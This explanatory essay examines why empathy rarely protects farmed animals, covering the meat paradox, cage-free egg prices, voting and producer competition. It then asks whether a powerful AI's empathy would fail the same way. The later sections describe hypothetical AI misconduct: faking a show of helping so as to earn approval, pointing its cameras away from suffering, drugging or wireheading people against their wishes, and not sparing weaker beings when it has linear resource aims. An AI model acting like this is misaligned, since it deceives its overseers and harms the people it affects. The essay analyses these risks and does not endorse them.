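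Bastian and Loughnan argue that calling meat natural, normal or necessary takes away people's sense that they chose to eat it. People feel dissonance mainly about things they have freely chosen, so someone who believes humans have to eat meat has less to feel bad about. Someone who instead says that meat is nice admits to having a choice and puts the pleasure of eating above the animal's interests. In Tan and colleagues' first study, people who relied more on this reason tended to see less mind in animals (a correlation of −0.25), whether or not the researchers had just reminded them of slaughter.

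People can also tell themselves that farming is good for the animals. Bastian and Loughnan mention the smiling pigs and cows on menus and billboards, and the idea that humane processing makes up for the loss of life. Believing that one's own meat comes from well-treated animals has the same effect.

People don't always justify eating meat to escape guilt. Some may sincerely believe that meat is necessary for health, and Piazza's participants gave reasons because a researcher had asked for them. The studies show what people say in defence of meat, but not that they would feel worse without that defence.

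### Leaving the killing to others

Very few people who eat meat kill the animals themselves. A shopper adds a little to the demand for chicken, a company decides how many birds to raise, and workers the shopper will never meet kill them. This weakens the shopper's empathy because she doesn't see the animal and her own part in its death seems too small to matter. Bastian and Loughnan draw here on the psychologist Albert Bandura, who argued that people feel less responsible when they act on orders or when many others share in the act.

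Slaughterhouse workers can't keep the same distance, but most of their jobs don't involve killing. The political scientist Timothy Pachirat took a job in a cattle slaughterhouse in Nebraska and described it in *Every Twelve Seconds* (2011). More than a hundred people worked on the kill floor, but his co-workers regarded only the "knocker", who shot each animal in the head with a bolt gun, as the killer. They thought the knocker's job was uniquely damaging and unlike their own, though every animal they handled was there to be slaughtered.

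Slaughterhouse work seems to harm workers' mental health. *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment* (Slade and Alleyne, 2021), a review, found higher rates of depression and anxiety among slaughterhouse workers than among comparison groups. Distress from killing animals all day may help explain this, but slaughterhouse jobs are also dangerous, tiring and badly paid, which could make people depressed even if they felt no empathy for the animals.

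Bastian and colleagues suggest that workers who regularly see animals harmed may develop a lasting view of them as relatively mindless, and that farmers may develop the same view by treating animals as commodities. They did not test this. If they are right, the people who work most closely with the animals would be under the most pressure to stop feeling for them.

### How private defences become habits and institutions

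Most people feel no inner struggle when they buy a meat sandwich. To explain this, Bastian and Loughnan argue that people start by actively reducing their discomfort and end up in a society where it seldom arises.

In this account, the process starts with someone who wants to go on eating meat but feels bad about it. She finds a way to feel better, perhaps by deciding that cows don't understand much. This makes her more committed to eating meat, because the objection that troubled her is gone. After enough repetition, she eats meat from habit and the question no longer comes up. As other people do the same, meat-eating becomes a norm, and people then cite the norm as a reason ("everyone does it"). Institutions form around the norm, and children learn which animals are food before they are old enough to wonder why. People raised in such a society may never feel the conflict that started the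 process.

People may mostly learn to keep their empathy from affecting what they eat long before they enter a laboratory, which would explain why laboratory effects are small and depend on vivid reminders. This also makes the theory hard to test, because it predicts discomfort in people who notice the conflict and calm in people who have learned not to notice it. Researchers would have to follow a society over generations to see whether the calm came from earlier discomfort.

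Some of these arrangements also arose for practical reasons. Cities moved slaughterhouses away from the centre partly because of smell and disease, and shops sell boneless chicken partly because it is easy to cook. Both changes keep animals out of sight, which can stop empathy from affecting what people eat even if nobody intended that.

### Why empathy does not grow with the number of victims

Even people who do think about the animals do not feel empathy in proportion to their number. *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1993) asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group was told that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

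The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people decide how much they would pay to save birds from oil by picturing a single exhausted bird soaked in it, and that the strength of their reaction sets the amount. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, since nobody can imagine the separate feelings of thousands of beings at once. Each group in the experiment also saw only one number, so nobody could notice that they were valuing the larger rescue no more than the smaller one.

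Factory farming is close to the worst case for relying on empathy, because the animals that arouse little of it, such as chickens and fish, are farmed in such large numbers. They are so numerous partly because each one yields little food. A shopper who replaces beef with chicken out of sympathy for cows probably makes things worse. It takes well over a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one cow, so her choice will cause many more animals to live in factory farms.

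Concern, unlike empathy, can grow with the number of animals harmed. An official comparing two farming laws can multiply the harm to one hen by the number of hens, even though she feels no more for a million hens than for one. But she has to make this calculation deliberately, because her empathy doesn't prompt her to.

### What happens when people do think about the animal

*A Structured Literature Review of the Meat Paradox*, by Gradidge, Zawisza and colleagues, covers 73 studies and counts 70 as support for the idea that people feel a conflict between caring about animals and eating them, and act to reduce it. This support is weaker than it sounds, because only five of the 70 studies tested the idea directly by measuring discomfort. The reviewers counted the rest as indirect support if their results could be interpreted in terms of dissonance, and almost any excuse for eating meat can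 be. The other three studies proposed instead that people can comfortably hold contradictory views, that they have thought-out reasons for eating meat, or that they don't know the harm it does. The reviewers thought dissonance might also explain these results.

A more modest claim has better evidence and doesn't depend on dissonance being the right theory. When people are reminded of the animal, many of them feel more for it and say they are less willing to eat it. Some act on that feeling by giving up meat for good, since most vegetarians in Western countries cite the ethics of raising and killing animals as a major reason for their diet. People who want to keep eating meat therefore have a reason to avoid these reminders, and the studies of pop-ups and articles suggest that the most committed do. Other meat eaters don't need to make that effort, because shops and menus do little to remind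 them of the animal and slaughterhouses are far away.

Empathy for animals can be real and still protect hardly any of them, because people seldom feel it when they choose what to buy. But some people know how farmed animals live, feel bad about it and buy the meat anyway. For them, something else, such as the price, must matter more than the feeling.

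## How a small concern loses to price and competition

A shopper who doesn't buy the more expensive cage-free eggs may know how caged hens live and care about them a little, but care more about her money.

### The choice rule

Suppose an agent can get what it wants by a harsh method or by a kinder one that costs more. It takes the kinder method only if

*w* × *h* > *c*

Here *h* is how much the kinder method improves the other being's welfare, *w* is the value the agent puts on each unit of that welfare, and *c* is the extra cost. If better housing adds 10 units of welfare to a hen's year and a shopper values each unit at 20 cents, she will pay up to $2 for it. She buys it at $1 and refuses it at $5, even though she cares about the hen equally in both cases and is right about how much the housing helps it.

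Under this rule, the shopper's concern helps the hen only above a threshold, which at a cost of $5 is 50 cents per unit. If her concern doubled from 20 cents to 40, the hen's life would still be the same as if the shopper felt nothing.

The agricultural economists Jayson Lusk and Bailey Norwood use a fuller version in *Speciesism, altruism and the economics of animal welfare* (2011), which splits what a person will pay to improve an animal's welfare into a private part and an altruistic part. The altruistic part is a weight multiplied by what the improvement is worth to the animal. In principle, researchers can measure that worth because animals make trade-offs too. They could find out how much corn a pig would give up for another square metre of pen and multiply that by the price of corn. In an experiment Lusk and Norwood cite, pigs pressed a lever for food or for contact with another pig.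 As the number of presses required went up, the pigs cut back on company much more than on food.

Part of what shoppers pay for higher-welfare products is for benefits to themselves. In one survey, 78% of Americans believed that high standards of care make meat safer and tastier. The amount shoppers pay therefore overstates what they would pay for the animals' sake alone.

### What better housing costs, and what people will pay for it

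Estimates of the cost of keeping hens out of cages depend on who makes them. The Humane League, a campaign group, puts the extra production cost at 19 cents a dozen. Caputo, Lusk and colleagues (2023) used money from the egg and grocery industries to survey American egg producers for *The Transition to Cage-Free Eggs*. The producers expected cage-free costs to be at least 8–19% higher, depending on the type of expense, and revenue to be 8% higher.

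The cost gap between cage-free and conventional eggs is usually bigger for shoppers than for producers. The Humane League says that big retailers often charge $1 to $2.50 more for cage-free eggs. Average prices were closer in November 2021, at $1.17 a dozen for conventional eggs and $1.64 for cage-free. In late March 2026, supermarkets were advertising conventional eggs at $1.28, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026). That June, some stores advertised a dozen cage-free eggs at $0.99 and others at $4.48.

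Cage-free hens in the United States lay on roughly 83% of days, or about 25 dozen eggs a year, according to USDA (2026). Keeping a hen out of a cage for a year therefore costs $4.75 if the Humane League's figure of 19 cents a dozen is right, and $12.50 if the gap is 50 cents a dozen.

Most estimates of what people will pay come from choice experiments, in which respondents pick between imaginary cartons with different labels and prices. Faunalytics' *A Calibrated Auction-Conjoint Valuation Method* describes a study by Norwood and Lusk that combined such choices with auction bids. On average, Americans would pay $0.95 more for a dozen cage-free eggs and $2.02 more for two pounds of pork from pigs raised on pasture. Lusk (2018) surveyed over 2,000 egg buyers and found an average of $1.16. Caputo and colleagues surveyed 961 people and found $1.31.

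These averages would more than cover the extra production cost, but people's answers varied widely. Half of the buyers in Lusk's survey would pay no more than 30 cents extra. Caputo and colleagues sorted their attentive respondents into three groups. The largest group (55%) put no positive value on the cage-free label (−$0.10). Another 26% would pay $2.51 more, and the remaining 19% would pay $3.74 more. Heng (2013) found that most consumers would pay between 21 and 49 cents more for better conditions for hens.

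Each shopper applies the rule to her own purchase, so a few generous people can't make up for the rest by raising the average. Lusk estimated that cage-free eggs would take 64% of the market if they cost the same as conventional ones, 45% if they cost 50 cents more and 33% if they cost a dollar more. As *c* rises, more buyers fall below the threshold, even though their feelings about hens haven't changed.

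Real shoppers are less generous than these respondents. In California in 2018, cage-free eggs cost an average of $1.37 more per dozen and made up only 15% of eggs sold. *The price of happy hens*, by Chang, Lusk and Norwood (2010), used store data and found an average premium of 57% for cage-free eggs, which most shoppers would not pay. About 42% of that premium reflected the colour of the eggs rather than the hens' living conditions. *Consumer Impact of Animal Welfare Regulation in the California Poultry Industry* also used real purchases and concluded that Californian households value cage-free eggs more than conventional ones, but by less than the extra cost of producing them, so a cage-free mandate would leave consumers about $106 million worse off.

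### Paying for hens whose eggs one will never eat

To isolate the altruistic part, Lusk and Norwood ran an auction in which participants could gain nothing for themselves. They recruited people in Dallas, Chicago and Wilmington, North Carolina, and explained how features of a farm affect the animals. Participants then bid to move 1, 100 or 1,000 hens from a cage farm to one with an indoor aviary and outdoor access, knowing they would never eat the eggs.

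After the bidding, the researchers randomly picked one participant in each session and compared that person's bid with a secret price. If the bid was higher, the participant paid the secret price and the hens were moved. Participants do best by bidding what the move is worth to them, because the bid determines whether they pay but not how much.

| Hens moved | Median bid | Average bid | Share bidding zero |
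|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.98 | 33% |
| 100 | $1.00 | $14.69 | 29% |
| 1,000 | $2.00 | $57.18 | 29% |

The median participant would pay 50 cents to give one hen a better life. Even by the Humane League's low estimate, that is about a tenth of what it costs to keep her out of a cage for a year. For 1,000 hens, the median bid works out to a fifth of a cent per hen. People showed the same insensitivity to numbers when asked about birds drowning in oil ponds.

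A few high bidders produced the large averages. Only 8% of participants bid more than the average for 1,000 hens, and excluding them lowers that average from $57.18 to $4.92. Some of the high bids may also be exaggerated, since only one of the roughly 25 people in each session might have to pay. The low bids are harder to dismiss, because participants had just heard in detail how the hens live and so weren't bidding out of ignorance. Two thirds bid something, which suggests that most had some concern for hens but would not pay much to act on it.

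### How small a weight people put on animals

Psychologists also estimate the weight by asking people to choose between helping humans and helping animals. The researcher changes the number of animals until the respondent can't decide. If someone is torn between saving one person and saving 50 pigs, they value each pig at a fiftieth of a person.

Faunalytics' *When Do 100 Dogs Equal One Human?* describes two experiments that asked 268 children and 286 adults to choose between saving varying numbers of humans and varying numbers of dogs or pigs. The psychologist Lucius Caviola helped to run them. Almost all the adults would save one human over even 100 dogs or 100 pigs, so they give a pig less than a hundredth of the weight they give a person. Children aged five to nine were much readier to save the animals, which suggests that the low weight adults give animals is partly learned.

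Lusk and Norwood describe a telephone survey about a technology that could end the suffering of either one human or some number of farm animals. The survey asked whether the technology should go to the human. Respondents were equally likely to agree and disagree when the number of animals was about 11,500, which implies that one animal's suffering counted for roughly 0.00009 as much as a human's. This figure is rough because it marks where the whole sample split evenly, and some respondents would probably have chosen the human whatever the number.

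People may rank animals this low because they think animals have simpler minds, or just because animals aren't human. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) found that species membership itself plays a central part. Participants also gave mental capacity more importance when judging animals than when judging humans. Many thought every individual should put its own species first, so a pig would be right to favour pigs. By that standard, people could hardly complain if another kind of being gave them little weight because they weren't its own kind.

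These dilemmas measure only part of *w*, because the respondent gives up nothing with either choice. A shopper's concern for a hen is how much she would give up for any stranger, multiplied by how much she values a hen compared with a human stranger. Suppose she would pay $1,000 to spare an unknown person a year of suffering like the hen's, and gives a hen the weight from the telephone survey. She would then pay about nine cents to spare the hen, but sparing it costs at least $4.75. She therefore leaves the hen in the cage, although neither her concern for strangers nor the weight she gives a hen is unusual or cruel.

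The rule also fits people's treatment of animals better than their treatment of one another. Most people won't kill one person to save several others. Caviola (2020) found that this reluctance to harm some for the sake of others weakens as people value the victim less. It is strongest for humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees, pigs and objects. People weigh harm to a pig against the benefits each time, whereas something close to a prohibition protects a person.

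### Why people vote for what they won't buy

In November 2018 Californians voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, matched votes in 18,837 precincts with sales in nearby stores. On average, 62% of voters supported the ban in a year when 85% of the eggs sold were not cage-free, so many people must have voted to ban the kind of eggs they were buying.

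Vukina and colleagues explain this with a version of the choice rule. Suppose every carton of eggs from caged hens bothers a person a little, whoever buys it, and she would pay λ to remove one carton. Switching to cage-free eggs removes only her own carton, so she switches only if λ exceeds the price difference. If a ban passes, she pays the same price difference on her own carton, but everyone else's caged eggs disappear as well. She should support the ban if λ multiplied by the total number of cartons exceeds the price difference. If λ is one cent, she would never buy cage-free eggs at $1.37 extra, but she would come out ahead from a ban that removed as few as 138 cartons.

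On this account, people are willing to do more for animals than they do when shopping. Each buyer pays the full extra cost of treating hens better, but everyone who cares about hens shares the benefit, so buyers are tempted to let others pay.

The data fit this explanation without proving it. The gap between votes and purchases was wider where cage-free eggs cost more, as the model predicts, but almost any theory would predict that, since higher prices put buyers off. Lusk and Norwood's auction counts against the explanation. The median participant said they would pay $2.25 to move every laying hen in the country out of cages. At the 2018 price gap, a Californian who eats about 300 eggs a year would have paid about $34 more a year for cage-free eggs. Either Californian voters cared much more than the auction participants did, or many of them weren't thinking about the cost.

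*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the gap in a laboratory with real food and money. About 80% of those who chose a snack made with eggs from caged hens then voted to ban such snacks. The results gave some support to the idea that people don't realise they are buying eggs from caged hens, and none to the public-good explanation, in which people free-ride on others' purchases. Both mistakes and free-riding probably contribute in real markets. Free-riding is more troubling for anyone who relies on empathy, because better information would not remove it.

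### How competition stops producers who care

A producer who cares about hens faces the same rule with higher costs. Suppose ten egg companies each sell a million dozen eggs a year. Eggs from caged hens cost $1.00 a dozen to produce and sell for $1.10, so each company makes $100,000. Eggs from cage-free hens would cost $1.20 a dozen to produce. Each owner would give up $30,000 a year for her own hens to live better.

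If all ten farmers switch together, their costs rise equally and they can raise the price to $1.30. Each still makes about $100,000, and her hens' welfare improves, which she values at $30,000. If one switches alone, buyers who care only about price won't pay her more than $1.10. She loses ten cents on every dozen, or $100,000 in all, and the value she places on her hens' welfare makes up for less than a third of that.

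The table gives the result for one owner, counting her profit and the value she puts on her hens' better lives.

| | The other nine use cages | The other nine have switched |
|---|---|---|
| She uses cages | $100,000 | $290,000 |
| She switches | −$70,000 | $130,000 |

An owner who keeps her cages while the others switch makes $290,000 because she can sell at $1.29, just under their price, and still produce for $1.00. She is better off with cages whatever the others do. All ten owners reason the same way, so they all keep their hens caged and make $100,000 each, although each would rather have the $130,000 that would come from all of them switching.

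In this example, competition makes it more expensive for an owner to act on her concern, but doesn't reduce the concern itself. When the companies all make the change together, their customers pay the extra 20 cents, so acting on her concern costs an owner almost nothing. An owner who makes the change alone pays the 20 cents herself, and she cares enough to give up only three cents a dozen. A rule that binds every producer can therefore work even when appeals to individual producers fail.

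An owner who cared enough about her animals to accept a financial loss would not solve the problem for long. She would have less money to invest than her rivals and might eventually have to sell to one of them. Over time, the remaining owners would tend to be those who care least or who have learned not to act on their concern.

Real egg producers work on thin margins. Humane Society International's *HSI Producer Economic Survey* (2024) found that many of the producers it surveyed, especially in Asia, made no profit. *Egg Prices Fall as Supply Grows* (2026) reports that American farmers received 93% less for their eggs in May 2026 than a year earlier, and that eggs for processing sold for eight cents a dozen, far below the cost of production. A farmer in that position can't afford an extra 19 cents, even if she cares about her hens.

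Caputo and colleagues modelled what would happen if the cage-free share of American eggs rose by 20 percentage points, with production costs 20% higher and no change in demand. Producers' profits would fall by $72.5 million a year, not counting the cost of new buildings. In a survey, producers were more willing to invest in cage-free barns when the buyer offered a contract that covered their costs plus a margin. This is consistent with cost holding them back, but it doesn't show that they wanted to switch for the hens' sake. Most producers in the survey rated conventional housing as better for affordability, efficiency and the environment.

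The example is also exaggerated, because not every customer buys the cheapest eggs. Some people pay more for cage-free eggs, so a producer can switch alone and sell to them. The number of cage-free hens in the United States grew from 94 million in December 2021 to nearly 149 million in July 2026. Caputo and colleagues attribute the earlier growth partly to consumer demand, but also to state laws and pledges by large retailers. These laws and pledges limit how far a rival can undercut a producer who switches.

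### Breeding for yield

Breeding can make animals worse off without anyone intending it. A company that breeds meat chickens keeps the birds that grow fastest on the least feed and raises the next generation from them. If fast growth also gives the birds weak legs or strained hearts, the company has a financial reason to correct these problems only where they reduce the amount of meat. Selection therefore doesn't remove pain that doesn't slow growth.

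A farmer choosing between chicken breeds faces the same price pressure as an egg company choosing housing. In *The Cost and Market Impacts of Slow-Growth Broilers*, Lusk, Thompson and Weimer (2019) calculated that slower-growing chickens cost 11–25% more per pound to produce. A farmer would need a wholesale premium of 10 to 36 cents a pound to earn as much from them as from fast-growing birds. If the whole American industry switched, consumers would lose $450 million a year and producers $3.1 billion.

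In Europe, more than 200 food companies have signed the European Chicken Commitment, which requires slower-growing breeds, more space and better surroundings. Poultry World's *Economics of slow-growing broilers* (2023) puts the extra cost at an average of 18% per kilogram of carcass. AVEC's *Costs and implications of the European Chicken Commitment in the EU* (2024), which the poultry industry commissioned, puts it at 37.5% per kilogram of meat. Part of the difference arises because the two use different measures and the slower-growing birds carry less meat for their weight. Advocates also accept that the commitment raises costs. Compassion in Food Business' *Mitigating economic and environmental impacts is critical to delivering better welfare* (2024) gives three reasons: fewer birds fit in each shed, each bird eats more feed for the same amount of meat, and farmers can raise fewer flocks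 a year.

Even AVEC's higher figure is only 60 euro cents per bird. Because slower-growing birds yield less meat, replacing the meat of one conventional chicken costs about a euro extra. For that euro, a chicken would have more space and a body that causes it less pain. Yet only a fraction of chicken in Britain meets the equivalent standard. Royal Veterinary College's *New research from the RVC reveals differing views* describes interviews with 30 people familiar with the scheme, and one of the main obstacles was that consumers' purchases don't match their understanding of welfare.

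Breeding can also widen the price gap over time. Each improvement in the fastest-growing birds makes ordinary chicken cheaper, so the extra cost of choosing slower breeds rises unless they improve equally quickly. A farmer whose concern stayed the same for thirty years could accept that extra cost at the start but no longer accept it by the end.

### Whether wealth makes an agent more generous

Whether a rich enough agent would spare weaker beings depends on how much it values additional resources. Some people hope it would, because sparing them would take only a small share of what it has.

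Suppose an agent has *R* = 10¹² units of resources. Sparing the weaker party would take one unit, and the agent values their being spared at *w*. It also has another aim that could use all its resources.

Suppose first that the other aim is linear in resources, so that each additional unit is worth as much as the one before. An agent that wants to build as many of something as possible has an aim like this. If it spares the weaker party, it gets *R* − 1 units' worth of its aim plus *w*, compared with *R* if it doesn't, so it spares them only if *w* > 1. This condition doesn't depend on *R*, so an agent with a trillion units is no more willing to spare them than one with ten.

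Now suppose that the other aim is worth the natural logarithm of *R*. Each additional unit is then worth less than the one before, and only multiplying its resources gives the agent the same gain each time. It spares the weaker party if

log(*R* − 1) + *w* > log *R*

which means that *w* must be greater than log(*R* / (*R* − 1)). For large *R* this is almost exactly 1/*R*, so a value of *w* just above 10⁻¹², or one trillionth, is enough.

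| Resources held | Concern needed, linear aim | Concern needed, logarithmic aim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.105 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 10¹² | 1 | 10⁻¹² |

The difference comes from what the agent would do with the unit if it kept it. An agent with a logarithmic aim has already put its resources to their best uses, so the trillionth unit adds practically nothing, and almost any concern for the weaker party outweighs it. The equivalent loss for a person with $100,000 would be a hundred-thousandth of a cent. An agent with a linear aim can use the trillionth unit as well as the first, so it gives up the full value of every unit it spends on sparing the weaker party.

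The comparison depends partly on how much each agent cares about its aim. If an agent with a logarithmic aim cared about it a trillion times as much, its threshold would return to 1 at this level of wealth. But its threshold would still fall if it grew richer, unlike that of the agent with a linear aim.

For people's own spending, the logarithm is a reasonable approximation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a standard family of curves in which a number θ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. A θ of 1 gives the logarithm, and the usual estimates for people fall well within the range from 0.7 to 2. In this family the concern needed is about *R* to the power −θ, so even at 0.7 an agent with a trillion units would need a *w* of only about four billionths.

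An American who eats 300 eggs a year uses the output of about one hen. If cage-free eggs cost 50 cents more a dozen, she could keep that hen out of a cage for $12.50 a year. Few people would notice the money, but about half wouldn't pay it. Even a small cost can outweigh a weak enough concern, and $12.50 is a much larger share of her wealth than one part in a trillion.

The companies that raise the hens are also closer to the linear case. A company that exists to make money for its shareholders treats the last dollar of profit much like the first, so it does not become more generous to chickens as it grows. Each owner may have less and less use for additional money, but owners usually don't run the company on that basis, and they would lose business to competitors if they did.

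Designers may be able to choose how quickly extra resources lose value for an AI. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes training AI agents to place steeply diminishing value on money, computing power and other resources of their own. The training material includes first-person statements for the agent to adopt, one of which begins, "I am content with enough". Another makes an exception for other people's resources, so if a user wants the expected value of his own resources maximized, the agent should follow his preference. An agent trained this way could have modest wants of its own and still act as if each additional unit of resources were worth as much as the last when working for a client who values them that way.

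A mixture of aims is not safe either. Suppose an agent's aims are worth log *R* plus a millionth of *R*. As the agent grows richer, one more unit adds less and less to the logarithmic part but always adds a millionth to the linear part. With a trillion units, the agent would spare the weaker party only if its concern for them, *w*, were greater than about a millionth. That threshold is a million times what it would be without the linear part, and more wealth would never bring it below a millionth.

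## Whether an AI's empathy would fail in the same way

Empathy fails to protect farmed animals partly because people avoid feeling it, and partly because it is too weak to outweigh the higher price of treating animals well. Any agent with other aims could likewise care too little about others to treat them well when doing so conflicts with those aims. It is less obvious that an AI would avoid feeling empathy, since it doesn't eat meat and has no guilt about it to escape. That would depend on how its empathy works and where it came from.

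### Why a learner might look away instead of helping

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes traces both helping and avoidance to the same mechanism. He treats the human brain as a reinforcement learning system, which learns to repeat whatever led to reward, a signal inside the brain. He uses "sympathy reward" to mean a signal that is positive when a friend or someone we admire seems happy, and negative when they seem to suffer. He thinks a circuit deep in the brain produces it. The circuit is hypothetical, but his argument depends only on what the signal does.

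When a learner sees a friend suffering, the signal turns negative, and the learner comes to repeat whatever brings relief. Helping brings relief because the suffering stops. Failing to notice the suffering brings relief too, because the signal responds to how the friend seems to be doing, which may not be how the friend is doing. Byrnes lists five ways in which suffering can fail to trigger it:

1. The learner isn't thinking about the sufferer.
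2. The learner is thinking about the sufferer, but not as a being with feelings. It might see a person as a kind of automaton, for example.
3. The learner sees the sufferer as an enemy, so the suffering starts to seem good.
4. The learner sees the sufferer as unimportant, which weakens the signal without turning it off.
5. The learner believes that the sufferer is doing well.

All of these except hostility are familiar from how people treat farmed animals. Shoppers forget the hen, think of her as food, consider her unimportant or believe she lives comfortably. These could be innocent mistakes, but Byrnes argues that sympathy reward also gives people a motive to make them. Suffering is unpleasant to witness, so people look for reasons to think it isn't happening or doesn't matter.

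Suppose, for example, that a learner comes across someone in pain. If it watches without helping, it receives a sympathy penalty of 5. Helping ends the pain but carries a penalty of 3 for the effort. Looking away carries a penalty of 1 for the effort of thinking about something else.

| What the learner does | Sympathy reward only | With 3 in approval for helping |
|---|---|---|
| Watches without helping | −5 | −5 |
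| Helps | −3 | 0 |
| Looks away | −1 | −1 |

With sympathy reward alone, the learner gets the most reward by looking away, and making it more sympathetic would not change this. If watching lowered its reward by 50 instead of 5, it would have a stronger reason to stop watching, but helping would still lower its reward by 3 and looking away by only 1. A shopper who knows how hens live is different, because she would pay for better eggs if she cared enough.

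Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is "approval reward", his term for a signal that is positive when others think well of a person. People enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion. In the example, the learner helps because it gets 3 units of approval, and anything above 2 would outweigh the downside of helping. Byrnes also mentions love, and anxiety, which can force people to attend to something they would rather ignore.

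But approval depends on appearances. A learner could look away and spend 1 more on a show of helping. If the show earned the full 3 units of approval, the learner would finish with +1, more than it would get by really helping. Approval therefore protects the weaker party only if someone whose opinion the learner values can tell real help from a show of it. A superintelligent AI might care what other AIs thought of it but not what humans thought.

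Looking away may not remove all the discomfort, because people can suffer just from thinking about a friend in trouble far away. Byrnes gives the example of a big spider, arguing that brains react to the belief that it is nearby as well as to the sight of it. Otherwise, people would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes, even with the spider still there.

Suppose that a share *r* of the sympathy penalty *s* remains after the learner looks away, and that helping earns approval *a*. Looking away now costs 1 + *rs*, and helping costs 3 − *a*, so the learner helps if

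*rs* + *a* > 2

If *r* is zero, no amount of sympathy is enough by itself. If half the penalty remains, any *s* above 4 is enough, and the learner in the example would help even without approval. An AI's designers would therefore need to worry about *r* as well as *s*. Byrnes points out that in most AI research on reinforcement learning, a system can't get reward merely by thinking. If designers penalized a robot only when its cameras showed someone suffering, they would give it a reason to point the cameras elsewhere.

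### Making people feel better against their wishes

Sympathy reward could also cause trouble by working too well. It responds to how people feel, which often differs from what they want. Byrnes says it gives us some motivation to put unhappy people into a machine that feeds them pleasant experiences, or to slip antidepressants into their drinks. He thinks it pushed people towards performing lobotomies. Approval reward pushes the other way, because people don't like being treated like this, and it usually outweighs sympathy reward.

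An AI with strong sympathy and no interest in approval would lack that restraint. LeCun has suggested that an AI might feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans. This proposal has the same weakness, since drugs can produce joy, although he would also require the AI to submit to humans. In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, Hewson (2024) proposes giving AI an intrinsic motive to be kind, and defines kindness as altruism that aims to maximize the reward of others. If "reward" means a signal in someone's brain, an AI might find it easier to change the signal than to improve the person's life.

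An AI could also misjudge people's preferences by assuming they resemble its own. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a learner loosely inspired by the golden rule. The learner has no access to others' rewards, so it applies its own to them to avoid harming them. This makes sense for physical injury, which is bad for almost everyone, but it would be a poor guide for an AI that had no use for sleep, food or privacy.

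These dangers have little in common with factory farming, where people give the animals' feelings too little weight. Someone who accepted the whole comparison with farmed animals could still overlook these dangers.

### Whether empathy would arise by itself

Designers might not have to build empathy into an AI. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that empathy may appear as a side effect of learning efficiently.

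His argument starts from the fact that no learner can try every situation to find out how rewarding it is, so it has to predict. One part of the learner builds a general model of the world, and another part, the reward model, estimates how good or bad each situation in that model would be. The world model represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways because the two situations have much in common. Keeping an entirely separate set of concepts for other people would take at least twice as much storage and data. The reward model gives similar estimates for similar situations, so once it has learned that the learner's own pain is bad, it estimates that her pain is bad too. This is a mistake from a selfish point of view, but it makes the learner care about her.

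Sutskever gave a similar explanation of human empathy for animals. Millidge cites experiments in which rats would not press a lever for food if it also shocked another rat. His theory also predicts less empathy for beings that differ more from the learner, which fits the finding that people feel less empathy for species more distantly related to them. But a mechanism that evolved specifically for empathy could also explain both results, so they don't show which explanation is right.

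Millidge thinks an AI might represent human experiences much as it represents its own, because developers train AIs largely on human writing. But an AI that runs in a data centre and can copy itself has a very different existence from a person, which he sees as a reason for doubt. He also thinks larger models might either extend their empathy more widely or draw finer distinctions between themselves and others, so we can't tell from his theory whether more capable AIs would have more empathy.

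Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that a learner would soon correct the mistake. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta because the two look alike, but only until the first bite. Seeing someone else eat is even easier to tell apart from eating, because the observer stays hungry. Suppose a baby gets a reward of 10 from a hug and at first expects 8 from seeing someone else get one, but gets nothing. If each such experience halves the expectation, it falls to 0.5 after four experiences.

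Byrnes accepts that thoughts about oneself and others continue to overlap, since a person uses many of the same concepts for both. But he denies that this overlap is enough to motivate anyone. In his view, lasting empathy needs a further mechanism, such as sympathy reward, that makes other people's happiness rewarding in itself.

Some readers argued that empathy could arise in a different way. People have to predict what others will do, and they may do this by simulating them, so imagining someone's misery could make them miserable too. But one commenter who found this plausible added that people can avoid the feeling by not simulating the other person, and that they lose almost nothing by doing so if the other person has no power. People can buy eggs, for example, without knowing what a hen is feeling. An AI that no longer had to persuade humans or bargain with them would have less reason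 to imagine how they felt.

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, thinks morality depends more on people's surroundings than on an inborn tendency to empathize. In a society with working laws, people seldom gain by hurting others, and they come to see it as wrong rather than just unwise. He thinks few people object to slaughtering animals mainly because it is legal and widely accepted, and that most would come to think it wrong if it were illegal and taboo. Byrnes objects that usefulness alone doesn't make something a moral rule. For example, nobody thinks it's wicked not to use a bookmark, though using one is usually a good idea. He believes people adopt moral rules largely to impress those they admire.

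Byrnes has the better argument about an AI that keeps learning from its own rewards, because such an AI would keep finding that other people's pleasures are not its own. His argument applies less clearly to a system whose developers stop training it before release, since any empathy it still has at that point could last.

Even then, empathy might not protect people. Millidge himself says it is no "silver bullet", because people learn to suppress it. He describes a brain-imaging study in which Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab adolescents at first responded with empathy to people on both sides, but then suppressed their response to the other side. He concludes that they must have learned to do this, because evolution can't fix in advance who a person's enemies will be. An AI with the kind of empathy he describes might feel less for humans because they were unlike it, and could learn to suppress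 what it did feel.

### Whether a machine could care at all

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that machines lack the biology on which caring depends. In humans, for example, the hormone oxytocin strengthens empathy and plays a large part in how parents look after their young. If a machine can't care without something similar, an AI with some empathy for humans is impossible, and the factory farming analogy, which assumes such an AI, doesn't apply.

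He may be right about feelings, but a machine can have concern without them. A program that plans routes for delivery vans can count the risk to pedestrians against each route, and it will then choose safer roads without needing oxytocin.

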